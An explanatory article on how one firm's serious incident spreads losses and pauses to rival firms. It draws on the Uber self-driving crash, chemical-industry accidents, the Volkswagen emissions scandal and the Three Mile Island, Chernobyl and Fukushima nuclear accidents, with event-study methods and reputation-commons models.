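# How one developer's serious incident spreads costs and pauses across an industry

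## What does it mean for one developer's incident to cost the others?

Incident contagion occurs when a serious incident at one firm leads to losses or restrictions at other firms in its industry. Those firms can lose customers, see their share prices fall, face new rules or halt work. Researchers in management, economics and finance have looked for this effect in industries including chemicals, cars and bagged salad. It became a practical concern for companies building the most capable AI systems in the summer of 2026, when a series of security incidents led more than one of them to review its safeguards and pause training.

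For example, on 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was controlling the car, with an operator in the driver's seat, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Within three days, two companies that had neither written the software nor employed the operator had paused tests of their own. Toyota halted tests of its system on US public roads (The Japan Times, 2018), and the start-up nuTonomy stopped testing in Boston (Insurance Journal, 2018).

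Toyota and nuTonomy were bystander firms, meaning firms in the same industry that had no part in the incident. *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct* (Paruchuri and Misangyi, 2015) uses "bystander" in much the same way, for companies that lose value when another company admits to irregular accounts.

Other firms can also gain from an incident when customers or investors leave the firm at fault for its rivals. This substitution makes damage to a rival's reputation harder to measure, as *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with a market of three car makers. Volkswagen and BMW both benefit from German engineering's reputation, and Ford does not. If Volkswagen cheats, BMW loses some buyers who now think less of German engineering and gains others who would have bought a Volkswagen, while Ford only gains buyers. BMW's sales figures reflect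 only the net change, so steady sales after a rival's scandal could hide a loss of reputation.

Finance researchers have long studied the same opposing forces. Lang and Stulz (1992) examined them among the competitors of bankrupt companies in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*. Which force is stronger may depend on how people explain the event. In *Goofus or Gallant?*, Han, Pollock and Paruchuri (2023) propose that rivals gain when outsiders attribute misconduct to something specific to the offender, and lose when outsiders see a problem that many firms share.

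### Five routes

Customers and the public can turn away from a whole category of product. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's study of the US chemical industry, gives the example of contaminated spinach in the United States. When the news broke, sales of all salad products fell, including those of firms with no contamination.

Investors may sell shares in a company that had no incident because they expect weaker demand or stricter rules, or because they suspect it has the same fault. Barnett and King cite earlier research showing that one drug company's recall lowered its rivals' share prices. An investment analyst interviewed for Paruchuri and Misangyi's study described examining an offending company's competitors for signs of the same misconduct.

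Regulators and courts often treat an industry as a single group. The US government could not work out which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to fund the Superfund clean-up. Barnett and King note that a common policy is also easier to administer, and leaves less room for corruption, than one fitted to each firm. A court judgment against one company can also raise costs for others if it gives later plaintiffs an argument to use against them.

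Insurers can pass the cost of one developer's incident on to others even if no rules change. Suppose an insurer covers ten operators in a young industry and has too few claims to price them separately. One large claim against one operator would then raise the premium for all ten.

A shared cause is a design, component, supplier or method that several firms use and could fail for all of them. If three developers bought the same sensor, and it couldn't detect pedestrians at night, a crash involving one developer's car would be evidence that the other two developers' cars could fail the same way.

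After one developer's incident, customers, investors, regulators and insurers can all impose losses on another firm even if its product is sound. If the incident has a shared cause, the other firm's product may also be dangerous, so the incident is a warning too. A firm with a sound product needs to convince outsiders that it is different, while a firm that uses the suspect sensor needs to stop and check it.

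In the days after an incident, a bystander may not know which position it is in. When Toyota halted its tests after the Uber crash, it said it could not speculate on the cause. Outsiders have some reason to judge a group by one member. Firms in an industry make close substitutes and, as Barnett and King point out, therefore tend to use similar processes, so news about one carries some information about the rest. But suspicion can also go well beyond the evidence. Bachmann and colleagues found that other German car makers lost US buyers after the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, although consumers at the time had no technical or economic reason to think those makers were involved.

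### A reputation held in common

Firms share a reputation when outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. King, Lenox and Barnett called this a "reputation commons" in 2002. It arises when one firm's actions change what observers think of another firm, or of the whole industry. Their examples included the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which damaged the public's view of all chemical companies, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. After the spill, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that his firm would "have to live with the sins of our brothers".

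The word "commons" refers to an old problem about shared pasture and fisheries. A fisherman who takes more fish keeps all of the extra catch, while everyone who fishes there bears the loss of stock. Reputation can't run out as fish can, but the incentives are similar. A firm that skimps on safety keeps all the money it saves, but its rivals bear part of the damage if an accident follows. Bachmann and colleagues describe this as a public goods problem, in which firms may do too little to sustain the group's reputation and may be too willing to risk harming it.

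Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, put the problem into a formal model. Each of *n* identical firms chooses whether to pay a cost *C* for a precaution that removes its risk of an accident. Without the precaution it has an accident with probability *P* and then expects to pay *L* in liability. Every accident also costs every firm in the industry something in lost reputation. Write Δ*R* for the amount by which one firm's precaution lowers the expected reputational loss of each firm. A firm looking after its own interests takes the precaution only if

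*C* < *PL* + Δ*R*.

The industry as a whole comes out ahead whenever

*C* < *PL* + *n*Δ*R*.

Firms underinvest when a precaution's cost falls between those two limits. Suppose there are ten firms and a precaution costs $3 million. It saves the firm that takes it $1 million in expected liability and reduces each of the ten firms' expected reputational losses by $0.5 million. The firm declines because its own benefit is only $1.5 million, even though the total benefit to all ten would be $6 million.

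In the model, whether firms take the precaution depends on how strong the reputational link is. No firm does if the link is very weak and the precaution costs more than the liability it avoids, and every firm does if the link is very strong. In between, some may invest while others do not, provided that each further accident hurts the industry more than the last. Baniak and Grajzl also show that a shared reputation can partly make up for weak liability law by giving firms another reason to take care. But it can also lead firms to buy precautions that cost society more than they are worth. So although firms may invest less than is best for the industry, it does not follow that they would be more careful if each had a separate reputation.

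King, Lenox and Barnett expected the strength of the link to vary between industries. A few large companies with market power can better withstand pressure from outsiders, and firms that make raw materials attract less attention than firms that sell to the public. Critics will also find it harder to act together if they are numerous, scattered and unlike one another.

In the economist Jean Tirole's (1996) model of group reputation, people see an individual's track record only imperfectly, so they also judge that individual by the group's past behaviour. The earlier version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), adds that the group's reputation would play no role if people had perfect information about individuals, and that no member would have an incentive to protect it if people had none. Newcomers can therefore suffer for misconduct that took place before they arrived, even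 after the culprits have left.

Tirole's groups were made up of individuals, such as the workers in a firm, and management scholars later applied the same logic to firms in an industry. Those firms share the damage unevenly. Paruchuri and Misangyi studied 725 US companies around 84 announcements of accounting restatements in 2004. They distinguish two judgements that investors make at the same time: how far to blame the industry as a whole, and how far to suspect a particular bystander. They predicted that blame would spread further from a well-known offender, and less far when the offender had dismissed employees over the affair or was already under government investigation, because investors would then blame particular people. Among bystanders, they expected familiar firms to suffer more and firms with visibly strong governance to suffer less. Their results broadly supported these predictions.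 However, the evidence concerns accounting, where investors have little reason to fear new rules aimed at one industry, and that fear is much more plausible after a fatal accident.

### Who decided to stop

In a peer pause, a bystander firm halts testing, training, trials or sales after another firm's incident. News reports tend not to distinguish among stops that a regulator ordered, stops that an authority requested and stops that the firm chose. All three kinds occurred in March 2018.

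On 26 March, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered Uber to stop operating self-driving cars on the state's roads. Uber had already voluntarily halted its testing in every city, as Fortune (2018) and Transport Topics' *Arizona Suspends Uber’s Autonomous Vehicle Testing* reported, but after the order it could no longer decide for itself when to resume in Arizona. Neither halt was a peer pause, because Uber was the firm at fault.

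In Boston, transport commissioner Gina Fiandaca said the city had "temporarily asked" nuTonomy and another start-up, Optimus Ride, to pause testing on public streets while it reviewed their safety procedures with them. NuTonomy said it had complied. But WBUR's *Boston's Walsh Puts Self-Driving Vehicle Tests On Hold After Arizona Fatality* (2018) attributes the pause in its headline to Mayor Marty Walsh, who told reporters, "We put the program on hold". A reader could conclude from this that Boston had issued an order, or, from a list of companies that paused, that nuTonomy had acted unprompted. Such a request is probably closer to an order than its wording suggests, because a company that tests on a city's streets has good reason to keep the city's goodwill.

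Toyota chose to stop. Its spokesman gave as the reason that the crash "may have an emotional effect on our test drivers".

An ordered pause is evidence of what a regulator believed and had the power to do. Only a pause that a firm chose can be strong evidence of the firm's own judgement, and even then the firm may not have stated all its reasons. A count of "companies that stopped" that includes both kinds will overstate how readily firms restrain themselves.

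### Measuring the cost from share prices

Much of the evidence on incident contagion comes from event studies, which compare how a share price moved around an event with how it would normally have moved. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard method. The researcher picks an event window, often the day of the news and the day after, and uses an earlier stretch, for example the previous 120 days, to learn how the share usually moves with the market. The usual formula is

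expected return = α + β × market return,

where β measures how strongly the share follows the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

A hypothetical bystander firm has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. After a rival has a fatal accident, the figures are as follows.

| | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
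| Day of the accident | −0.5% | −0.6% | −3.1% | −2.5% |
| Day after | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.7% | −0.5% |
| Both days | | | | −3.0% |

The share price rose on the second day, but by less than expected. If the firm was worth $10 billion beforehand, the two-day abnormal return amounts to a loss of about $300 million.

That figure might be chance. Suppose the share's daily return typically differs from its expected return by 1.5 percentage points. Over two days, the typical gap would be about 2.1 points, and a gap of at least 3.0 points in either direction would occur about one time in six without any accident. MacKinlay therefore warns that a test on a single event is unlikely to be useful, and averages over many events.

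Averaging across bystanders reduces noise less than it would if their shares moved independently, because one accident hits them all on the same day and shares in an industry move together. Suppose ten bystanders each lost 3.0%. If their shares moved independently, the average would typically vary by only 0.7 points by chance, and the evidence of an effect would be overwhelming. With a correlation of 0.5 between their abnormal returns, the average would typically vary by about 1.6 points, and the same 3.0% loss would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. MacKinlay calls this problem clustering. One remedy is to treat all the bystanders as a single portfolio, which gives a sounder test but leaves only one observation per accident.

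Even a clear result shows only what investors expected to happen to profits, which may not be what happened. The method assumes that investors respond quickly and rationally, and other news on the same day can distort the result. An abnormal return is also a net figure that combines contagion and substitution, and it does not show why the share price moved. The same 3% fall could reflect fear of new rules, fear of lost customers or a well-founded suspicion that the bystander uses the same faulty part. Barnett and King criticized earlier financial research for this reason, because it had established that one firm's error can hurt a whole industry but had not isolated how. Such studies also exclude companies without traded shares, including many young technology firms.

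## How large are the costs to other firms, and when do rivals gain instead?

Measured losses to other firms range from a fraction of 1% of share value after an ordinary chemical accident to almost a quarter of annual US sales after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The first figure comes from Barnett and King, who measured what investors expected after 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries. The second comes from Bachmann and colleagues, who estimated how car buyers responded to one of the largest industrial scandals in recent history.

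Older share-price studies that Barnett and King cite fall nearer the lower end. A drug recall took about 1% off the value of a portfolio of 50 rival companies. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic methyl isocyanate gas, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Managers elsewhere in the chemical industry soon warned that an accident at any firm would now hurt all of the industry's firms. Barnett and King tested whether investors behaved as if that were true.

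The study covered fires, explosions and leaks that were reported in newspapers between 1980 and 2000 and injured or killed someone. It excluded accidents that coincided with other company news, such as a change of leadership, and excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each of the remaining 92 accidents, it calculated five-day abnormal returns for other firms with chemical operations, drawn from a sample of 735.

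The firms responsible for the accidents lost an average of 1.0% of their share value. Over the two decades, another firm with a plant in the same narrow branch of the industry could expect to lose 0.15% after an accident of average severity, which injured three or four employees, and a further 0.83% if the accident killed an employee. Chemical firms in other branches did almost a percentage point better, so ordinary accidents did not lower share values across the whole sector.

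That average combines periods with very different losses. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other firms in the same branch about 0.3% of their share value. From 1985 to 1989 it cost them about 1.1%, or $110 million for a firm worth $10 billion. From 1990 the loss was negligible. Insurers also seem to have become warier after Bhopal. In 1985 a broker said the disaster had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", even to chemical businesses that posed no danger to the public.

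The comparison rests on fewer accidents than the size of the dataset suggests. Barnett and King had 30,751 pairings of an accident with a bystander firm, but only about 4% date from before Bhopal and about 17% from the five years after it. That probably means a handful of accidents in the first period and around fifteen in the second. The number of accidents matters more than the number of pairings because pairings that share an accident are not independent. The increase fits what managers and insurers said at the time, but the exact figures of 0.3% and 1.1% are less certain.

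### What Responsible Care changed

The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a set of codes that its US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, began issuing in late 1989. From 1990, the association required its members to take part. Members gave plant tours, met local officials and told neighbours about the risks, while the association spent millions on advertising. No outside auditor checked whether members followed the codes.

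Barnett and King found that, once the programme existed, accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry. But after an accident at another company, members' shares did no better than non-members'. Each member was therefore paying for a programme whose measured benefit went to its competitors, including non-members. It is unclear why firms would do this. Large chemical companies, which buy a great deal from one another, may have pressed their suppliers to take part, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

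Barnett and King think openness explains the improvement. People who already know what a plant handles and how often things go wrong there learn less from an accident, so they have less reason to revise their view of similar plants. This remains an interpretation, because Barnett and King did not measure how much outreach each firm did. They did test whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the change, and found that the time since the disaster did not. The result for accidents at member firms also held when they allowed for differences between years, so some other change around 1990 is less likely to have produced it.

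A companion study, *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett, 2007), suggests instead that Responsible Care members gained a benefit that non-members did not. It examined volatility, meaning how widely a share price swings. Chemical firms' shares became more volatile after Bhopal, and volatility later fell for members but not for non-members.

The two results can both be right, because a firm's share price can become steadier in general and still fall as far as any other after an accident. But firms chose whether to join, and those that did tended to be larger and more focused on chemicals, which may explain some of the difference in volatility.

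Barnett used volatility because beta, the measure of how strongly a share follows the market, would have been misleading. Earlier research that he cites found that Union Carbide's beta fell from about 1.08 to 0.54 after Bhopal, and that other chemical firms' betas fell too. Union Carbide's shares had stopped moving with the market in their usual way, but they had not become safer, as investors often assume when beta falls. Using the old beta for months after the disaster would have given wrong estimates of the company's expected returns, and therefore of its abnormal returns.

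None of these share-price results shows that chemical plants became safer. Research that Barnett and King cite found that Responsible Care members did not reduce their pollution faster than other firms. An industry can evidently reduce contagion by explaining itself better, without reducing the underlying hazard. After the period Barnett and King studied, the programme got new leaders, partly because of articles about its members' pollution record. Some members reportedly faced discipline for lax behaviour.

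### Separating lost reputation from gained customers

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 500,000 diesel cars with software that made them appear to meet emissions limits during tests. Bachmann and colleagues studied how the scandal affected US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the German makes outside the Volkswagen group.

In the version of the study that Bachmann and colleagues published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2023, the damage to shared reputation cost these makes 34.6% of their annual US sales. An earlier version, a 2017 working paper, put their loss at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. That figure is not directly comparable with the 34.6% because it is a net loss, after counting the buyers who left Volkswagen for another German make. A May 2021 revision has the same headline estimates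 as the published article and gives a full breakdown.

| Effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Vehicles a year | Share of 2014 US sales |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to shared reputation | −244,607 | −34.6% |
| Buyers leaving Volkswagen | +77,342 | +11.0% |
| Changed opinion of diesel | +1,300 | +0.2% |
| Net effect | −165,965 | −23.5% |

The net loss was $7.7 billion. Buyers who switched from Volkswagen offset about a third of the reputational damage, so total sales alone would understate the damage by that much.

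In a simpler initial comparison, Bachmann and colleagues found that annual sales growth at the other German makes fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to non-German makes after the scandal. Leaving out diesel cars barely changed the result, so a general retreat from diesel could not explain it. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reputation, because both groups may have gained former Volkswagen customers.

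To separate the two effects, the researchers estimated where Volkswagen's customers would have gone, using surveys in which recent car buyers named the car they bought and the one they had most seriously considered instead. If many Volkswagen buyers name a BMW as their second choice, BMW should gain customers when Volkswagen becomes less attractive. Buyers tended to see German cars as close substitutes. By the model's estimates, Volkswagen's lost appeal would have raised sales of Japanese, Korean and American makes by less than 1%.

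The researchers then modelled how much a buyer values each car:

value to buyer = *xβ* + *ξ* + *ε*

Here *x* stands for the car's price and features, such as weight and fuel economy, and *β* for how much the buyer cares about each. The term *ξ* covers qualities that buyers can see but researchers can't, and *ε* is the buyer's personal taste. The features in *x* include three markers that apply only after the scandal: one for Volkswagen group cars, one for other German cars and one for diesels. If BMW sold fewer cars than expected, given its price, its features and the customers it should have gained from Volkswagen, the marker for other German cars captures the shortfall.

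That marker came out at −0.327. The model's average price effect was 1.590 for every $10,000, so the loss in value was

0.327 ÷ 1.590 × $10,000 ≈ $2,057 per car.

The equivalent loss for Volkswagen's own cars was $3,057. The researchers calculated the sales figures in the table by starting with the 2014 market, before the scandal, and recalculating sales with and without each change in buyers' opinions. They held prices fixed, but letting car makers adjust their prices gave similar results.

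The evidence that other German makes suffered is stronger than the evidence on how much they suffered. The estimate of −0.327 has a standard error of 0.175, so a conventional 95% range runs from no damage to about twice the estimate. Treating the different versions of each car model differently gave a somewhat larger and more precise estimate. The statistical model's net loss of 23.5% is far bigger than the 9.2-point fall in the simpler comparison. Because 2016 is the only year after the scandal in the statistical model, anything else that hurt German makes that year could have inflated the result.

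Car buyers do not seem to have suspected BMW or Mercedes-Benz of cheating. The share of Twitter posts that were positive about the other German makes fell by 3.5 percentage points, from about 12%, but the share of negative posts did not rise. Negative posts about Volkswagen rose sharply. The university tests that led to Volkswagen's exposure had also included a BMW, which passed. Later scandals involving German car makers came after the period the study covers.

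### When a rival comes out ahead

Whether a rival loses or gains overall depends on which of the two effects is larger. Suppose company B sells 100,000 units a year when its competitor, company A, has a fatal accident. The accident puts some people off the whole type of product, and B loses 8,000 sales. Company A loses 20,000 customers, and a quarter of them switch to B. B gains 5,000 sales from them, so its sales fall by 3,000 overall, or 3%.

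If, before the accident, an independent inspector had published a report showing that B's product did not contain the part that failed, fewer customers would abandon B. Reputational damage would reduce its sales by 2% instead of 8%. B would still gain 5% from A's former customers, so its sales would rise by 3% overall.

Similarity to the firm at fault is harder to assess, because it tends to increase both effects. Naumovska and Lavie (2021) studied this in the US software industry in *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct*. They followed 242 listed companies between 1991 and 2001, when the US financial regulator took action against 16 firms for misrepresenting their finances (INSEAD Knowledge, *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*). They measured how far each company's products overlapped with those of the accused firm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

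Accused firms lost 31% of their share value over three days, and their rivals lost an average of 2.0%. Rivals' losses grew with their overlap with the accused firm up to a point, then shrank, and became gains above an overlap of about 0.9. An accused firm had about 76 rivals on average, and only five or six of them were above that level.

A company with nearly identical products can offer the accused firm's customers a replacement, while one that resembles the firm only moderately attracts suspicion but few new customers. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the closest rivals, while banks and insurers did not, which suggests that some of the damage came from investors who did not look closely at what each company sold.

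Among carmakers, the effect on rivals can depend on country of origin as well as the product. Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, tracked online comments about 48 car models during recalls by Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler. Complaints about one model tended to be followed by complaints about others. According to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, a 1% increase in concerns about a rival model was associated with a loss of $3.8 million in monthly sales, and complaints spread more readily between brands from the same country. Borah and Tellis also found that the recalled car's nearest rival from another country gained sales. Their method relies on which complaints came first, so general news about car safety could explain some of the apparent spread.

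### Shared inputs, causes and visibility

A shared cause can affect share prices too. Diestre and Rajagopalan (2014), in *Toward an Input-Based Perspective on Categorization*, predicted that after an accident with an input, investors would lower their valuations of other companies that used it. They tested this with 78 toxic chemical accidents and the share prices of 270 manufacturers that had not caused them. The results supported the prediction, and the losses were larger if regulators had already acted against the chemical. Investors had some reason to react this way, because an accident with a hazardous chemical is relevant to any company that stores it, whatever the company makes.

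Customers often know less than investors about what goes into a product, so a rival can gain sales even when its product has the fault they are trying to avoid. After Toyota recalled cars over their accelerator pedals, General Motors offered incentives to buyers and advertised several of its brands heavily. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) point out that some of those brands used the same pedal. A driver who left Toyota because of the recall could therefore have ended up with the same pedal in a different car.

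More serious incidents tend to cause larger losses at other firms. In Barnett and King's data, deaths increased the losses to other firms as well as to the firm responsible. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* similarly reports that more severe accusations of fraud do more harm to other firms in the industry.

The cause matters too, although the evidence is less consistent. Paruchuri, with other co-authors, found that a crisis caused by one firm's failure of competence improved the reputations of its rivals, which can look better by comparison. This fits the proposal by Han, Pollock and Paruchuri that rivals gain when outsiders blame something specific to the offender. But rivals can also lose when the firm is not to blame. After someone fatally tampered with Tylenol, a painkiller, in 1982, companies selling over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion, according to research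 that Barnett and King cite. A poisoner could have tampered with other brands as well. The effect on rivals may depend mostly on whether people think the same thing could happen to their products.

Two studies of the firms at fault suggest that outsiders distinguish between causes. In *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility*, chemical incidents that involved safety violations reduced companies' share value more than those caused by equipment failure, human error or vandalism. Park and Rogan (2019), in *Capability Reputation, Character Reputation, and Exchange Partners' Reactions to Adverse Events*, studied 57 US gas pipeline operators and the businesses that shipped gas through their pipes. A good reputation helped an operator keep and win customers after an accident, but much less when the cause had been within the operator's control. Rivals may still suffer when one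 firm is clearly to blame, because customers might wonder whether the whole industry cuts corners instead of deciding that one firm was careless.

A rival fares better if outsiders can see how it differs from the firm at fault. In the fraud research, the spillover affected rivals more when investors found their condition hard to judge. Rivals gained value in less competitive industries and lost it in competitive ones. One likely reason is that customers who leave a firm with few competitors have few places to go, so each competitor gets more of them.

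### Which incidents get studied

Researchers tend to study incidents that people noticed. Bachmann and colleagues chose the Volkswagen scandal partly because it was sudden and received enormous press coverage, which makes its effects easier to detect. Contagion is also likely to be strong under those conditions. Barnett and King covered many lesser accidents, but they left out 15 that injured nobody, because accidents that small did not measurably affect even the responsible firm's share price. Those accidents probably had little effect on other firms either.

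Some recalls do not harm competing brands. Mackalski and Belisle, in *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall*, examined a 2003 recall of butter made by Land O'Lakes, an American dairy company. The recall hurt sales of the company's other products and, briefly, of supermarkets' own brands, but not of competing brands. By contrast, *The spillover effects of positive and negative buzz on brand attitudes* (2023), which covers 648 brands in 43 product categories over five years, reports widespread spillovers. Given this broader sample, contagion is probably not limited to famous scandals. But the study measured people's opinions of the brands, and a slightly worse opinion may not reduce sales much.

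Leaving out extreme cases creates the opposite problem. Barnett and King's averages exclude Bhopal, the kind of event chemical companies most wanted to avoid. They take no position on whether losses of around 1% led the industry to create Responsible Care, but they believe firms feared the effect of a much larger accident. A company deciding how much to spend on preventing contagion would need to know both the usual loss and the chance of a catastrophic one, and studies of ordinary accidents estimate only the usual loss.

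## How did three nuclear accidents change the cost of every reactor?

Three nuclear accidents have been large enough to show what a catastrophe can cost other firms: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Governments imposed most of those costs by requiring new equipment, withholding licences or closing plants. Customers played little part. In 1979 most American households had to buy electricity from a local monopoly, so a utility stood to lose or gain few customers after an accident at another company.

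### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened and failed to close, and cooling water drained out. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. In May the owner, General Public Utilities, told shareholders it faced bankruptcy without government help, according to *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident*. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the US Congress's auditors, put the cost of clean-up and repair at $500–600 million. Other utilities eventually contributed about $150 million through their trade association.

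Investors marked down shares across the industry. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) describes a dramatic effect on share returns at electric utilities generally. Utilities with more nuclear capacity lost more, and so did those with reactors near large cities. Among utilities that relied heavily on nuclear power, those already in trouble with the regulator did worse than the rest. This pattern suggests that investors expected stricter rules and closures, and tried to predict which utilities they would affect.

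The size of the losses is harder to establish. The best-known event study, *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983), added up abnormal returns over time. A later paper, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, warns that such results may mislead because small errors accumulate. If the expected daily return is wrong by 0.05 percentage points, the total is wrong by 3 points after 60 trading days. An earlier event also makes it harder to isolate the accident's effect. Two weeks before the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, had shut five other plants because a computer program used to design their pipes had miscalculated earthquake loads. *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors* therefore examined both events.

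The NRC then came under pressure from Congress and from within to put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones, and it held utilities to stricter operating standards (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). It issued no operating licences until February 1980, and no full-power licence until that August. Utilities with nearly finished plants paid for the delay. At 10% interest, each idle year would have cost the owner of a $1 billion plant $100 million, plus the cost of replacement electricity.

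But the Three Mile Island accident was only one reason that new reactor construction stopped in the United States. Utilities cancelled many orders afterwards, but the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* notes that no company started building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013, a gap that began two years before the accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had planned for and construction was already running late, so reactors were becoming an unattractive investment even before the accident raised their cost.

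### The Babcock and Wilcox shutdowns

Babcock and Wilcox had supplied nine of the reactors then licensed to operate in the United States, including both at Three Mile Island. Its steam generators held relatively little water and could boil dry within minutes if the supply failed, so operators had less time to respond than in other designs.

In September 1977 a relief valve had already stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock and Wilcox plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. A Babcock and Wilcox engineer then urged the company to give its customers clearer instructions, but it still had not done so when the same mistake destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

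By late April 1979, only four of the seven Babcock and Wilcox reactors outside Three Mile Island were running: Duke Power's three units at Oconee, South Carolina, and Rancho Seco in California. The NRC's *Three Mile Island Follow-up* (1979), a cable sent to foreign regulators on 27 April, set out a timetable for shutting all four to make changes, and said that reactors already out of service would stay shut until their owners had made the same changes. The NRC guessed that the work would take about a month.

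The operators agreed to shut down before the NRC ordered them to. The cable describes a schedule that the operators had accepted and reports that the commissioners voted 3–2 to make it a formal order. The order to Duke Power is dated 7 May, nine days after the first Oconee unit was due to stop. That summer the NRC (1979) told a member of Congress that it had "ordered" all the plants of similar design to shut down or stay shut, but did not mention the agreement.

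However, the operators negotiated this pause under threat of an order rather than choosing it freely. The commissioners had spent that week meeting about whether to shut the plants, and Duke Power had warned of an immediate 23% rate rise and rotating blackouts if all its units closed together, according to *Friday April 27, 1979*, a digest of New York Times stories. Duke settled for brief, staggered shutdowns.

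The NRC's *Notice of Authorization to Resume Operation* (1979) lists what Duke had to do:

- make all three emergency water pumps start automatically and able to supply any of the three reactors, and until then station someone at each pump with a direct line to the control room
- write procedures for controlling the emergency water supply without the plant's main automatic control system
- wire the reactor to shut down automatically if the main water supply or the turbine failed
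- analyse what would happen after a small leak, and tell operators how to respond
- send every licensed operator to Babcock and Wilcox's simulator for training on the Three Mile Island accident.

Each item addresses part of what went wrong in Pennsylvania. The second and third Oconee units could keep running if Duke finished the work before their deadlines. The NRC cleared all three units on 18 May.

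| Reactor | Position on 27 April 1979 | Permission to run | Time lost before permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee 3 | Due to stop on 28 April | 18 May | 20 days |
| A second Oconee unit | Due to stop on 12 May | 18 May | 6 days at most |
| The last Oconee unit | Due to stop on 19 May | 18 May | None required |
| Rancho Seco | Due to stop on 28 April | 27 June | About 2 months |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, unit 1 | Already shut | 31 May or 14 June (NRC records differ) | At least 5 weeks |
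| Crystal River 3 (Florida) | Already shut | 6 July | At least 10 weeks |
| Davis-Besse | Already shut | 6 July | At least 10 weeks |

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected to the staggered timetable in a petition of 10 May. It argued that the NRC had let two Oconee units run only because it wrongly feared an electricity shortage, and submitted an analysis showing ample reserves. The NRC (1979) refused the petition, saying that it had judged safety "without regard for questions of power availability". But the same letter records that one commissioner, Peter Bradford, considered the power supply relevant to his judgement on the timing of the shutdowns.

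The NRC kept Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor shut until after a public hearing, and it did not restart until October 1985. Its owner had to show that it was fit to run a reactor at all, while the other utilities only had to fix specific faults.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor, an RBMK, could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, and it lacked the strong containment building usual in the West. The NRC concluded that the accident called for no immediate changes to American plants. Investors may have agreed, because US utilities with more nuclear capacity did not lose more of their share value than other utilities, although they had after Three Mile Island.

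Other RBMK reactors had the same design flaws that helped cause the Chernobyl accident, so Soviet engineers altered their fuel and control rods to make them more stable. Lithuania, which inherited two of these reactors, had to promise to close both to join the European Union. It closed one in 2004 and the other in 2009.

Countries with no RBMKs also closed reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. These closures were political, so no modification to an Italian plant could have reversed them.

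In the United States, Chernobyl made an earlier rule more expensive. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had required an evacuation plan for the area within about ten miles of each plant, so state and local governments could obstruct a reactor by refusing to take part. Suffolk County, New York, had already refused to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island. After Chernobyl, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts declined to submit plans for the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire.

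The Seabrook and Shoreham plants were both complete, but their start-up was delayed. In 1989, GAO's *Reviving the Nuclear Option* attributed the delay to public opposition to new plants. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt before the plant eventually opened. Shoreham cost more than $5 billion and never ran commercially. Local electricity customers paid for much of it, although Shoreham's owner had no part in either accident.

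### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), but other Japanese utilities also suffered almost at once.

In May, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to shut its Hamaoka plant, which stood on a coast where seismologists expected a large earthquake. Kan had no legal power to order the closure, but Chubu complied within days. As with Boston's request to nuTonomy in 2018, the company would have found it hard to keep refusing. Elsewhere, utilities stopped reactors for routine inspections and could not get approval to restart them, and by May 2012 Japan had no reactors running.

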